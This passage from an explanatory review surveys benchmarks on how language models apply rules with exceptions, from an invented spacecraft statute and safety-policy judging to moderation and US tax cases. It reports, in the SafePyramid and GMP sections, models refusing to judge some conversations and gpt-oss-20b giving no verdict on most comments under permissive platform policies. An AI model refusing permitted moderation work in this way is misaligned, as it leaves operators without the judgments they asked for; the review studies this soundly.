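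That is worse than if errors were independent and equally likely at each step. A model that got each step right 88% of the time would get all eight right in 0.88⁸, or 36%, of cases. When the researchers instead asked for one step per call, eight open-weight models answered between 43% and 99% of the eight-step questions correctly. Greater depth therefore reduced accuracy at constant length, mainly when a model had to work through all the levels at once. Few rules have exceptions eight deep, but a model judge told to reply with only "yes" or "no" must similarly work through every level of a rule at once.

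*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to legal exceptions. Its 1,440 puzzles give facts, rules, and priorities that settle conflicts between them, almost entirely in symbols. A program works out which claims stand. One argument can defeat a claim, and another can defeat that argument and restore the claim, as a counter-exception restores a general rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high reasoning effort, solved 88.1% of the puzzles in the first five of 15 levels and 76.5% in the last five. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 57.5% to 35.0%.

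Later levels have longer chains and more distractors than early ones, among other differences, so the decline alone doesn't show that depth causes it. One task, which asks the model for the status of each claim in a list, gives better evidence. Wrong answers were associated with longer derivations and with claims that remain undecided, but not with the number of claims in the question. Deveci and colleagues did not test any Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary models.

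They also checked whether the low scores for complete answers came only from many small errors multiplying, as in the product formula for exact match. In 45 of 47 groups of results, models got more complete answers right than independent errors would predict, which indicates that errors cluster in particular puzzles. If rule-based grading followed a similar pattern, a judge's average accuracy would not reveal the set of hard cases in which the judge gets several things wrong together.

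### The spacecraft rule

Simpson and colleagues tested models' decisions instead of their parsing. All three work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine that competes with the language models in their study. Their benchmark has 225 scenarios: 99 on two requirements for British citizenship, 68 on an invented statute about spacecraft crews and 58 on an invented construction insurance policy. Each model received the rules and a list of facts, and answered whether the person or claim was eligible.

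The flight-readiness rule described earlier caused the most trouble in the spacecraft statute. It ordinarily requires 500 flight hours and a licence. Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and applicants with 1,000 flight hours are exempt on any mission.

The first two applicants below are illustrations, and the other three come from the benchmark.

| Applicant | Ordinary requirement | Age exemption | 1,000-hour exemption | Result |
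|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62, 100 hours, no licence, suborbital | no | yes | no | pass |
| 62, 100 hours, no licence, orbital | no | no (orbital) | no | fail |
| 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | no | no | yes | pass |
| 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | yes | no (orbital) | no | pass |
| 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital | no | no | yes | pass |

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected each of the last three applicants in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 accepted them every time. Opus rejected the 60-year-old even though this applicant meets the ordinary requirement and so does not need the exemption that the orbital mission cancels.

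| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68/68 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 68/68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61/68 | 67/68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62/68 | 60/68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51/68 | – |

The seven errors that Opus 4.6 made in March were very stable. Simpson and colleagues ran each of those scenarios ten times and got no correct answers in 70 attempts. If the model had more than a 4.2% chance of success on each attempt, the probability of 70 straight failures would be below 5%. Six weeks later, under the same model name and with the same prompt and test software, Opus 4.6 got all but one of the 68 scenarios right. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The two extra errors by Sonnet 4.6 could be ordinary variation.

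Simpson and colleagues attribute the change to unannounced model updates and use it to argue for their own engine, which gives the same answer every month. Whatever the cause, an accuracy figure for a hosted model may stop being true without a visible change of version. A department that tested its marking software in March would have no reason to test it again in April.

The insurance policy nests exceptions more deeply. It excludes the cost of repairing a defective part but covers other property that the defect damages. It does not cover property damaged only to reach the defect ("access damage"), unless the project is worth at least £100 million. Even then, it excludes access damage if the defect lies in the design, unless the project is worth at least £500 million. In March, GPT-5.4 decided 56 of the 58 scenarios correctly. In April, it decided all 58 and 16 new ones correctly, as did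 Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.6 got two of the 74 wrong.

Because the strongest models had reached the scoring ceiling, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. Each scenario combined several exceptions in one claim, set project values just above or below a threshold, or included facts that pointed to the wrong answer.

| Model | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 20 |
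| GPT-5.4, default effort | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 |

All three models that made errors got the same scenario wrong, which involves access damage on a £200 million project. They ruled that the claim was covered, presumably because the project is above the £100 million threshold. According to the answer key, an earlier clause blocks the claim before that threshold matters. The models may have failed to apply the clauses in order, or their answer may be a reasonable alternative, since no insurance professional has validated the key. Opus 4.7 also misjudged a £499 million project, just under a threshold.

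Simpson and colleagues have withdrawn a claim from an earlier version of their study that less reasoning made GPT-5.4 worse. The claim was based on the model getting 7 of 11 exception-chain scenarios right at low effort and 10 at the default. When they repeated the low-effort test with full logging, it got all 11 right, and they found no saved script that could reproduce the old figure. They suspect a fault in their test software. A similar fault had cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and counted them as wrong, which reduced its score on the same scenarios from 7 to 3. In the newer tests, GPT-5.4 did no extended reasoning at its default setting but did some at low effort, so the two labels are a poor guide to how much a model reasons. A planned replication with 66 scenarios was still incomplete in July 2026.

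The authors' commercial interest affects how much each part of the study can be trusted. They wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed, so the March error rates are not typical of ordinary cases. The engine's perfect score shows only that it follows the authors' encoding of the rules, which also supplied the answer key. The strongest models' near-perfect scores are more credible because they weaken the case for the authors' product.

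### How both results can be true

Models fail in different ways when parsing a rule than when deciding a case under it. NormBench requires every link in a provision, tied to exact words, while a decision requires only the clauses that matter to one set of facts. For example, a model can correctly decide that an applicant with 600 flight hours and a licence passes the spacecraft rule without understanding any of the exemptions. It can also get a yes-or-no answer right by luck, but almost never a full tree.

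The Aethis scenarios also supply the facts, and the rules are short and written in one style. All 68 spacecraft scenarios test the same statute, so a model could get them all right by reading that one text correctly. In that sense the benchmark contains only four rules, whereas NormBench has 1,790 different provisions by many drafters. Although a score of 68/68 is strong evidence that a model can apply the spacecraft statute, it is weak evidence that the model can apply a different one.

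Real judging falls between these tests. A model judge has to read unfamiliar rules, as in NormBench, but it usually has to produce only a decision. Chen and colleagues tested this combination by giving models a piece of law and the facts of a case, using questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 28.1% of questions whose law contains an exception, and on 25.7% of those where the exception affected the outcome. For GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the figures were 48.4% and 42.2%. Scores were somewhat lower when the exception affected the outcome, but they were already low across all questions with exceptions. Another model identified the questions where the exception affected the outcome, which adds some uncertainty.

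On this evidence, strong models from 2026 can follow a counter-exception in a short, clear rule when the facts are already settled. Nesting depth matters more when the model must also extract the rule's structure from unfamiliar text, or answer without working through the steps. Nobody has tested the same models on the same deep rules under both conditions, which would show how much each factor contributes.

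### Dropped exceptions and neglected exemptions

Chen and colleagues use the term "silent scope omission" for an error in which a model applies a general rule but leaves out an exception or counter-exception. The omission is silent because the answer still looks complete. For example, a grader might write, "The essay was late, but the student has a medical certificate, so there is no deduction." The stated facts are true, but a reader can't tell from the explanation that the student filed the certificate late.

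The direction of the error depends on which clause the grader drops. Dropping the certificate exception makes the grader too harsh, while dropping the late-filing clause makes the grader too lenient. A department that investigates only student complaints will find the harsh errors and probably miss the lenient ones.

Simpson and colleagues describe a different error, "exemption anchoring", in which the model treats an independent exemption as secondary to the main requirement. The 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours fails the ordinary requirement and is too young for the age exemption, but qualifies under the 1,000-hour exemption. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in every run in March. Simpson and colleagues found that most models treated the 1,000-hour exemption as if it depended on age. A grader makes the same kind of error if it rules against a bereaved student because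 their certificate is invalid, although the bereavement is enough by itself.

Missing an exemption always makes the decision too harsh. This fits the March results, in which every error on the main scenarios was a wrongful rejection. In the access-damage scenario, three models made the opposite error, granting cover where the answer key has a rejection. Wrongly applied exceptions are a larger concern in safety policies.

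It is often unclear from the final answer whether a model forgot an exemption or treated it as a minor consideration. A bereaved student without a certificate loses ten marks in either case, despite the bereavement exemption. A written explanation may help, since the model can mention the exemption there without letting it change the result. The remedy may differ too, because reminding a model of an exemption is of little use if it has already mentioned it.

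One experiment suggests how a model can mention an exception and still not apply it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models general rules about made-up things, such as "Kitylu", then added one fact at a time. After each fact, they asked whether a conclusion still held and whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened it. When GPT-5-mini had accepted a conclusion and the new fact defeated it, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening 95.4% of the time, but correctly answered whether the conclusion still held only 20.3% of the time. This resembles the grading error by Claude Haiku 4.5 described earlier, where the written reason was right but the verdict was wrong.

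The correct labels may not reflect much understanding, however. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order and asked about the fact's effect first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labelling defeating facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. The model seems to have needed to work on the conclusion before it could describe the effect. Without extended thinking, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points less accurate on facts that defeated its conclusion than on facts that supported it. Extended thinking cut that gap to under one point. But GPT-5-mini had a 67-point gap even though it also reasons before it answers.

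## Choosing and combining many rules at once

A model that decides cases under the spacecraft statute never has to choose which rule to apply. A chatbot operator's safety policy, however, usually contains many simple rules. It may have 30, most of them no harder than "do not reveal anyone's home address", and one conversation can break several of them or none. The model judging the conversation has to find the rules that apply and reject those that only share a topic with it. If two rules give different outcomes, it has to decide which takes precedence. It also has to list every violation, because an operator will probably treat a leaked address more seriously than a missing disclaimer.

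### One conversation under three policies

*SafePyramid*, released in June 2026 by researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tests these tasks together. It contains 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot on subjects such as privacy, fraud and medical or legal advice, each paired with three policies. The first policy has only independent rules, about 16 on average. The second keeps those rules and adds exceptions and conditional rules, for about 29 in all. The third has about 33 rules written in the terms of an invented regulatory framework, so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows about privacy or fraud. Under each policy, the judge must list every rule the chatbot broke, on average between five and seven.

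In one conversation, a startup founder wants to store voice recordings from customers' homes without asking for consent each time. Over ten turns, the chatbot names cloud services, sketches a database and writes a line of upload code, while repeatedly telling the founder to consult a lawyer. The table gives an example of each type of rule in the conversation's 30-rule policy.

| Type | Example | Correct decision |
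|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Rule 17: give no steps for collecting sensitive voice data without prompting users | Broken, because the chatbot lists the steps |
| Distractor | Rule 2: give no instructions for scraping voice recordings from public websites | Not broken, because nobody mentions scraping |
| Exception | Rule 18: if the user mentions children and the chatbot acknowledges this, Rule 17 no longer applies, but the chatbot must explain how to verify parents' consent | Rule 17 drops out, and the chatbot breaks Rule 18 instead |
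| Conditional | Rule 24: if the user has a tight deadline and asks for code, it is not enough to recommend a professional, as Rule 7 requires; the chatbot must also call the code educational and warn of legal penalties | The chatbot now breaks Rule 7, because it gives no warning of penalties |

Unlike the exceptions described so far, each exception in this benchmark also replaces the rule it switches off with a new duty.

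Under the 17 independent rules alone, the correct list for this conversation is 3, 4, 8, 9, 12 and 17. With the 13 exceptions and conditional rules added, it is 4, 7, 8, 9, 13, 18 and 20. A judge that ignored the additions would list three rules wrongly and miss four. Six of the 13 additions don't apply, though some come close. For example, one exception suspends the rule against upload code if the user says a senior engineer requires the practice and quotes a ticket number. The founder mentions the lead engineer but quotes no ticket number.

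One rule in the invented framework forbids "Deployment-Ready Material" while the conversation is in "Contested Standing" and nobody has completed a "Containment Verification". The judge has to look up each term. Code counts as deployment-ready. The standing becomes contested when the user claims an exemption, and the founder claims one for research. A verification requires the chatbot to ask for evidence and the user to answer with something checkable, such as a registration number. The judge must also track the conversation's standing from turn to turn.

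### Scores for the complete list

The table shows how often each model's list matched the reference exactly. The last two rows are OpenAI's guard models.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditional rules | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
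| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Many of GPT-5.5's failures were near misses. At the loosest of the benchmark's four thresholds, which usually allows one or two missed rules and as many wrongly listed ones, GPT-5.5 passed 90%, 82% and 60% of cases under the three policies. The scores leave out conversations that a model refused to judge (7.9% for GPT-5.5 and 5.1% for Claude Opus 4.7), which an operator would have to send to someone else.

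The guard models perform fairly close to the general-purpose models when the rules are independent, but they almost never return the correct list when rules interact. Most of their wrong lists are not close to correct. Of all the rules in either the larger guard model's lists or the correct lists, 52% appeared in only one of the two. Three other guard models cannot return a list. When they judged one rule at a time, they matched the full set of independent rules in 27%, 7% and 0% of cases.

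GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 wrote the policies and conversations and voted on the labels. For the invented frameworks, the models had to pass a short quiz on the definitions before voting. Nobody measured how trained people perform on the full task, so it is unclear how far 54% is from a good human score.

Some labels are open to dispute. Under Rule 20 in the voice-recording example, a chatbot that describes the database must warn the founder that a boss's claim to be exempt needs independent legal verification. The chatbot replied that such claims "need verification" and recommended a professional. The answer key counts this as a violation, though a lenient reader might disagree. Label errors matter more in longer policies. A 1% error rate would limit a flawless judge to 85% on 16-rule policies and 72% on 33-rule policies.

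### The number of rules and their interaction

GPT-5.5's score falls by 19 percentage points when the policy gains exceptions and conditional rules. The model may struggle with rules that depend on one another, but the drop may also occur because the policy grows from 16 rules to 29, which creates more chances for an error. The product formula from earlier can roughly separate these effects. If errors are independent, the accuracy per rule is the k-th root of the exact-match score for k rules.

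| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, exact match | Implied accuracy per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 96.2% |
| With exceptions and conditional rules | 28.7 | 35.3% | 96.4% |
| Invented framework | 33.0 | 12.9% | 94.0% |

The implied accuracy per rule does not fall between the first two rows. A judge that is right on 96.2% of rules would match the whole list for about 33% of 29-rule policies, slightly less than GPT-5.5 managed. The increase in the number of rules is therefore enough to explain the entire first drop.

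The calculation doesn't depend much on the assumption of independence. *SafePyramid* also reports the rules each model judged wrongly as a share of all rules in either the model's list or the correct one. For GPT-5.5, this share was 10.3% under the independent rules, 15.3% with exceptions and conditional rules, and 30.8% under the invented framework. These shares correspond to about 0.6, about one, and between two and three wrong rules per conversation, which gives accuracies per rule of about 96%, 96% and 91–94%.

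These accuracies overstate the model's performance, because many rules can never be on the correct list. Distractors never apply, and a conditional rule only changes the verdict on another rule. Counting only decisive rules and exceptions leaves about 8, 13 and 15 per policy and implies accuracies of 92%, 92% and 87%, which show the same pattern.

Interaction between rules may still make the task harder. The benchmark has no policy with 29 independent rules, which would be the proper comparison. The added rules may also be a mix of very easy ones (the user plainly quotes no ticket number) and hard ones, with an average that happens to match the rest. Other models fit the formula less well. Based on their scores on independent rules, Claude Opus 4.7 should match 38% of the longer lists, Grok 4.3 32% and the larger guard model 18%. They matched 30%, 19% and 2%, so interaction probably lowers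 their scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than expected, matching 30% instead of 20%. GPT-5.5 seems to struggle mainly with handling the whole policy at once, since it did slightly better on the interacting rules than on the independent ones when it judged one rule at a time with the related clauses already gathered.

The second drop is different because it is larger than GPT-5.5's earlier accuracy would predict. If its accuracy had stayed the same as with exceptions and conditional rules, it would have matched about 30% of the 33-rule lists, but it matched 12.9%. The unfamiliar vocabulary is the obvious explanation, but these policies also contain more exceptions (about seven instead of six) and more conditional rules (ten instead of seven). The researchers' checklists for these policies are also hard to reconcile, because one requires each rewritten rule to keep the exact logic of the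 original and another requires triggers and logic that differ from those in the earlier policies.

### Keyword matching and misfired exceptions

When the rules were independent, decisive rules caused most errors, often more than 90%. In a sample of GPT-5.5's errors on such rules, 54% came from matching words without checking what the rule covers. One rule, for example, forbade a chatbot to suggest that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. The chatbot had said that some people might argue for this, but had rejected the view, saying that most academic guidelines rule it out. GPT-5.5 flagged the mention anyway.

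Errors on distractors are rarer and have a similar cause. For example, a privacy rule banned advice on *exact* retention periods for biometric data, and the chatbot had suggested deleting the data "after the event, perhaps". GPT-5.5 overlooked the word "exact" and counted this as a violation. Overlooked qualifiers account for 58% of the sampled distractor errors.

When a policy includes exceptions, they are the largest source of errors for most models. The most common fault in GPT-5.5's sampled errors (43%) was applying an exception whose condition did not hold, whereas Chen and colleagues described models that leave exceptions out. In one of GPT-5.5's errors, the exception covered users who asked *only* about the ethics of balancing religious freedom against child welfare. The user also asked for detailed criteria for identifying abuse, so the exception did not apply. GPT-5.5 applied it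 anyway because of the ethics question, then faulted the chatbot for not meeting the duty that the exception substitutes for the usual rule. An error like this can both add an exception that does not apply to the list and remove a rule that does.

Many errors under the invented frameworks are closer to mistakes in listing rules than to misreadings of the conversations. A conditional rule makes some other rule stricter, so only that other rule belongs on the list. GPT-5.5 usually followed this convention in ordinary language, but under the invented frameworks it often listed the conditional rule as well, and its rate of such false positives rose from 2% per case to 26%. An operator who only wants to know whether the chatbot misbehaved could ignore most of these errors. Exact match counts them all, so the 12.9% probably understates how well GPT-5.5 understood the conversations.

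### Harmless requests that look like violations

Keyword matching is also the main pitfall in a benchmark that contains no model-written text. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) presents 225 requests that people might send to a technology company's AI system, and nine policies for screening them. About 53% of the requests comply with all nine policies, and each of the others breaks exactly one. Many compliant requests use words from a policy. For example, one policy forbids requests for session cookies or temporary session files, and a compliant request asks for the user's own working files to be stored temporarily and deleted after two days.

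A judge had to approve a compliant request or name the one policy that a bad request broke. gpt-oss-120b had the highest accuracy, 55.11%, with all nine policies in a single prompt. A judge that approved everything would have scored about 53% while missing every bad request. gpt-oss-120b let through only 8% of the bad requests, but it wrongly flagged 46% of the compliant ones. For another 36% of the bad requests, it noticed a problem but named at least one wrong policy.

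Asking about each policy separately lowered accuracy to 27.56% and gave each compliant request nine chances of being wrongly flagged. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, flagged every request and scored zero. It reached 53.33% when Cisneros-Velarde instead asked it to list the steps that would fulfil the request and say whether they involved the forbidden action.

Some of the policy names marked wrong may be defensible. One policy forbids requests for passwords, and another forbids requests for sensitive data, with credentials among its examples. A request for a colleague's password seems to break both, but the answer key allows only one. This overlap might partly explain why the model never got a pure match on the sensitive-data policy. All six models in the study are also open models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

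### Policies that permit what models usually flag

An operator may want to allow things that a model was trained to treat as harmful. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested how more than 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, moderated 2,000 comments under policies for four platforms. Each policy forbids a short list of behaviours and permits everything else. The policy for shopping reviews bans all insults. The policy for live chat at video-game tournaments bans insults about gender, hate based on religion or sexual orientation, and discrimination over disability, but lets players abuse each other in other ways.

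GPT-4.1's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.72 on the shopping policy and 0.51 on the gaming policy. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model reacts to offensive words even where the policy allows them. That may be true, but precision also falls when violations are rarer. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of permitted comments. If half of all comments break the policy, 82% of its flags are correct. If a fifth do, only 53% are, although the judge is as good as before. The gaming policy bans far less than the shopping policy, so precision would drop somewhat even if the model didn't react to offensive words. Tracking comments that one policy bans and another permits would test the explanation more cleanly.

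Refusals are a plainer sign of conflict between training and policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about 94% of the comments under three of the four policies, and gpt-oss-120b gave none on 38–46%, so Dong and colleagues left both models out of the main results. The versions that OpenAI adapted for moderation refused at most 4% of cases in *SafePyramid*. Training therefore appears able to reduce refusals, though the material in *SafePyramid* was also milder.

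The other half of the benchmark tests whether models report every violation in a text. Of its 1,400 texts, 980 contain violations, and 81% of those contain more than one kind, such as a racist remark that is also a personal insult. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 95% of the clean texts but found, on average, 81% of the violations in each of the others. Models did worst on rare categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score was 0.79 when every violation counted equally, but 0.54 when every category did, which gives a rare category like drug abuse as much weight as a common one like insults. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the three models whose votes produced the labels, which may have raised its score.

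### Finding a few rules among hundreds

A policy of 33 rules takes up only a few pages, but staff handbooks and insurance manuals can hold hundreds or thousands of rules, of which the judge may need five. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the RuleWorld benchmark to test how well models find and apply the relevant rules in a large set. Its rules are deliberately arbitrary ("if X is happy, then X will go to the forest"), so a model must find the right ones instead of guessing from common sense. Some questions need a single rule, some need up to eight independent rules, and some need a chain of up to four steps in which each conclusion feeds the next. The table shows accuracy with 1,000 rules in the prompt, written in ordinary language.

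| Model | One rule | Several independent rules | Chain of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 91% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 76% | 28% |

Irrelevant rules cause many of the errors. GPT-5.1 and two open models answered 74% to 90% of questions correctly when the prompt held only the rules they needed. With 1,000 rules in the prompt, they averaged about 46% to 67%. Questions that require applying rules in sequence are harder still, because the judge can't identify the next rule until it has worked out the previous step.

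Searching for the relevant rules first and showing the judge only those mostly did not solve the problem on RuleWorld. With 10,000 rules, keyword search put 37% of the needed rules at the top of its results, and search by similarity of meaning put 22% there. A judge cannot apply an exception that the search has left out, and its answer will not show that the exception was missing. Real rules are probably easier to search for, since a clause on bereavement is likely to share words with a bereaved student's email. Yu and colleagues also trained their own system, which looks up rules again at each step. It ranked 90% of the needed rules at the top but answered only 57% of questions correctly.

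A judge can also misuse rules from real documents even after finding them. For *RuleWeaver* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues took simple rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, and had a language model complicate each one in five rounds. The prompt contains 200 of the resulting rules. Each of the 96 scenarios requires applying five of them, and another model scores the answer out of 100 against a rubric.

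In results from August 2026, the highest score was 53.8 (GPT-5.5) when all five needed rules came from the same type of document and 50.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) when they came from different types. GPT-5.5 cited 69% of the needed rules in the first case and 52% in the second. Finding the rules is only part of the difficulty. Among the roughly 290 answers from all 11 models that cited all five needed rules, 66% misapplied at least one rule they cited. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 25.4 with 200 rules in the prompt, and only 40.5 when the prompt contained just the five it needed.

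These scores are low partly because Yu and colleagues switched off extended reasoning wherever the settings allowed it. Scores fell from 68 on scenarios that required two-step chains to 40 for three steps and 31 for four. Models that reason before they answer would probably do better. The rubric is also demanding, because each item earns all its points or none and several items reward following the reference chain of reasoning. A correct final answer can therefore still lose many points.

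### When separate rules disagree

Suppose a university guarantees a one-week extension to every student with a disability plan, while one of its departments allows no extensions on group projects. A student with a plan hands in a group project three days late. Neither rule mentions the other, so the judge needs a principle for choosing between them. Lawyers commonly prefer the rule from the higher authority, the later rule or the more specific one. The university is the higher authority, but if the department's rule is newer, the first two principles conflict. Specificity doesn't help, because the university's rule is narrower about students and the department's is narrower about assignments.

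Sometimes two rules seem to compete when both apply. In the voice-recording conversation, two conditional rules add requirements to the same duty on code examples. One requires encryption in the code, and the other requires a warning about legal penalties. The chatbot included encryption but gave no warning, so it violated the duty. A judge that thought it had to choose between the rules, and applied only the one about encryption, would wrongly clear the chatbot.

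Few benchmarks test whether models can work out which rule takes priority when the rules don't say. Each exception in *SafePyramid* gives the number of the rule it switches off, and RuleWorld contains no conflicting rules. RuleWeaver includes questions about which rule takes priority, and these had the lowest average score of its seven question types, 28.4 out of 100. Questions about special cases averaged 43.5. RuleWeaver has only 96 scenarios, an average of about 14 per type, so the exact ranking could easily change with a new set of questions. Priority questions may also score lower because they need longer chains of reasoning.

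Models seem to find exceptions harder than open conflicts between rules. They correctly applied 34.6% of exceptions, 42.7% of rules that contradict another rule, and 40.6% of rules that nothing may override. Yu and colleagues add all three features in the last of the five rounds, so the rules should otherwise be about equally complicated. However, the percentages count a rule that the model never cited as a failure, so they reflect both how hard a rule is to find and how hard it is to apply. The gap may exist because a contradiction or a word like "never" is easy to notice, whereas an exception matters only if the model checks its condition against the facts.

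## Applying tax, immigration and housing law

Language models wrote or reworked most of the rules in SafePyramid and RuleWeaver, so these may be easier or harder than the rules people live under. Testing models on statutes is one way to check, because legislatures wrote the exceptions to treat some people differently. The text is also public, so anyone can compare a benchmark's reference answers with it. In tax and a few other fields, a program can compute the correct outcome to the dollar. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) contrasts tax questions with ordinary maths problems, which need only a small set of universal rules that models learn in training. Tax questions also need rules that the model must take from the document it is given.

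The standard dataset of this kind is SARA, which Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They shortened nine sections of the US federal tax code and removed ambiguities, which left about 16 pages. Fifty of the remaining provisions contain an exception or a substitution, 34 cite another section, and 44 depend on another section without citing it. Each of the 376 cases is a few sentences long. In 276, the model must say whether a statement about the law is true, and in the other 100 it must work out how much tax someone owes. Most of the true-or-false cases come in pairs, one where a provision applies and one where it doesn't. Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a logic programming language, and the resulting program answers every question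 correctly.

### One couple's tax bill

OpenAI used a SARA case to demonstrate GPT-4 in March 2023. In the case, Alice and Bob married in 2012 and have a son, Charlie, born in September 2017. Charlie lives with Alice, and Bob lives separately from 2017 to 2019. Bob pays 60% of the cost of Alice's home and Alice pays 40%. In 2018, Alice earned $36,991 and Bob earned $41,990. They file a joint return and take the standard deduction. The task is to calculate how much tax they owe for 2018.

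| Question | Provision | Cross-reference or exception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are they married? | §7703(a) | Exception for spouses legally separated by decree | Yes, since there is no decree |
| Does living apart change that? | §7703(b), which refers back to §7703(a) | Exception for someone who files separately and pays over half the cost of a child's home, if the spouse was absent for the last six months of the year | No, since Alice files jointly and pays 40% |
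| Which rates apply? | §1(a) | Depends on "taxable income", defined in §63 | Joint rates |
| What is the standard deduction? | §63(c) | §63(c)(7) replaces the usual amount for 2018–2025 | $24,000 |
| Do they get personal exemptions? | §151, with dependants defined in §152 | Exception that sets exemptions to zero for 2018–2025 | $0, even if Charlie is a dependant |
| What is their taxable income? | §63 | Uses the two previous results | $78,981 − $24,000 = $54,981 |
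| What is the income tax? | §1(a)(ii) | None | $5,535 + 28% of ($54,981 − $36,900) = $10,597.68 |
| Do they owe unemployment tax? | §3301 | "Employer" defined in §3306(a) | No, since they employ nobody |

The dataset rounds the answer to $10,598. None of the relevant exceptions has an exception of its own, so the exception depth is only 1. The case is difficult because a reader must follow references between sections and notice when a condition is almost met. Alice almost qualifies as unmarried under §7703(b), because Charlie lives with her and Bob has been away all year. A reader who misses the words about separate returns and household costs would choose the wrong filing status and carry that mistake into every later line. Dates matter as much. In this tax bracket, each $1,000 wrongly added to or left out of the deductions changes the bill by $280.

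The couple's real tax bill would have been $6,216.72. SARA's edited text omits the lower rates Congress enacted for 2018–2025, and its makers warned that its answers would differ from those under current law.

### From nonsense statutes to whole tax returns

Early models did badly on SARA. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested the strongest GPT-3 model on 100 of the true-or-false cases. Its best score was 71%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. They then wrote short statutes about nonsense words, which could not have been in its training data. In one, section 1001(b) defines a "soultratessly" and section 1001(c) defines a "parkinse", a term that covers any "portle". When asked whether section 1001(b) applied to Alexis, a portle, GPT-3 restated the definitions and then wrongly answered that it did.

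GPT-4 did better but was still unreliable. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023), it got 67% of the 276 true-or-false cases right. Of the 98 tax bills it did calculate, 31 were within a dollar of the correct amount and 22 were off by at least 10%. The researchers found no arithmetic mistakes in its reasoning for those 22. In ten of them, GPT-4 had applied the exception that abolishes personal exemptions to a year before 2018, when that exception was not yet in force. GPT-5.5 made the same kind of error with exceptions in SafePyramid.

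Two later benchmarks were broader. *LegalBench* (2023), from which Chen and colleagues took questions, had many contributors and includes the SARA tasks. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) covers rules that companies and agencies use every day. It has 816 problems at three levels of difficulty, based on 95 rules on airline baggage fees, basketball transactions and income tax. Without a worked example, the strongest model tested, o1-preview, solved 54% of the easiest baggage problems and 21% of the hardest. On tax, it solved 72% of the easiest and 19% of the hardest. GPT-4o solved none of the hardest problems in either subject.

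Zhou and colleagues also found that models most often overlooked rules that apply only in special circumstances. Under one such rule, an airline charges only the higher of the overweight and oversize fees, but many models added the two. In the basketball problems, models confused similar rules, for example by giving a team below the salary cap an allowance reserved for teams above it.

Models from 2025 do much better on SARA. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) gave these models the statutes and asked them to answer directly. They counted a tax amount as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

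| Model | True or false | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 81% |

Calculating the tax owed is a harder test than judging a true-or-false case, because the tax can depend on all nine sections, while a true-or-false case names the provision to check. The amount is also much harder to guess.

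Actual tax returns remain difficult even for models from late 2026. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) asked models to complete whole returns, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% entirely right. Some errors were small, because models calculated tax from percentages where the official method uses a lookup table. Others came from the complicated eligibility conditions for family tax credits, and one wrong line often spoiled the lines after it. In October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, reported results on *TaxCalcBench* returns for the 2025 tax year:

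| Model | Returns entirely right | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |

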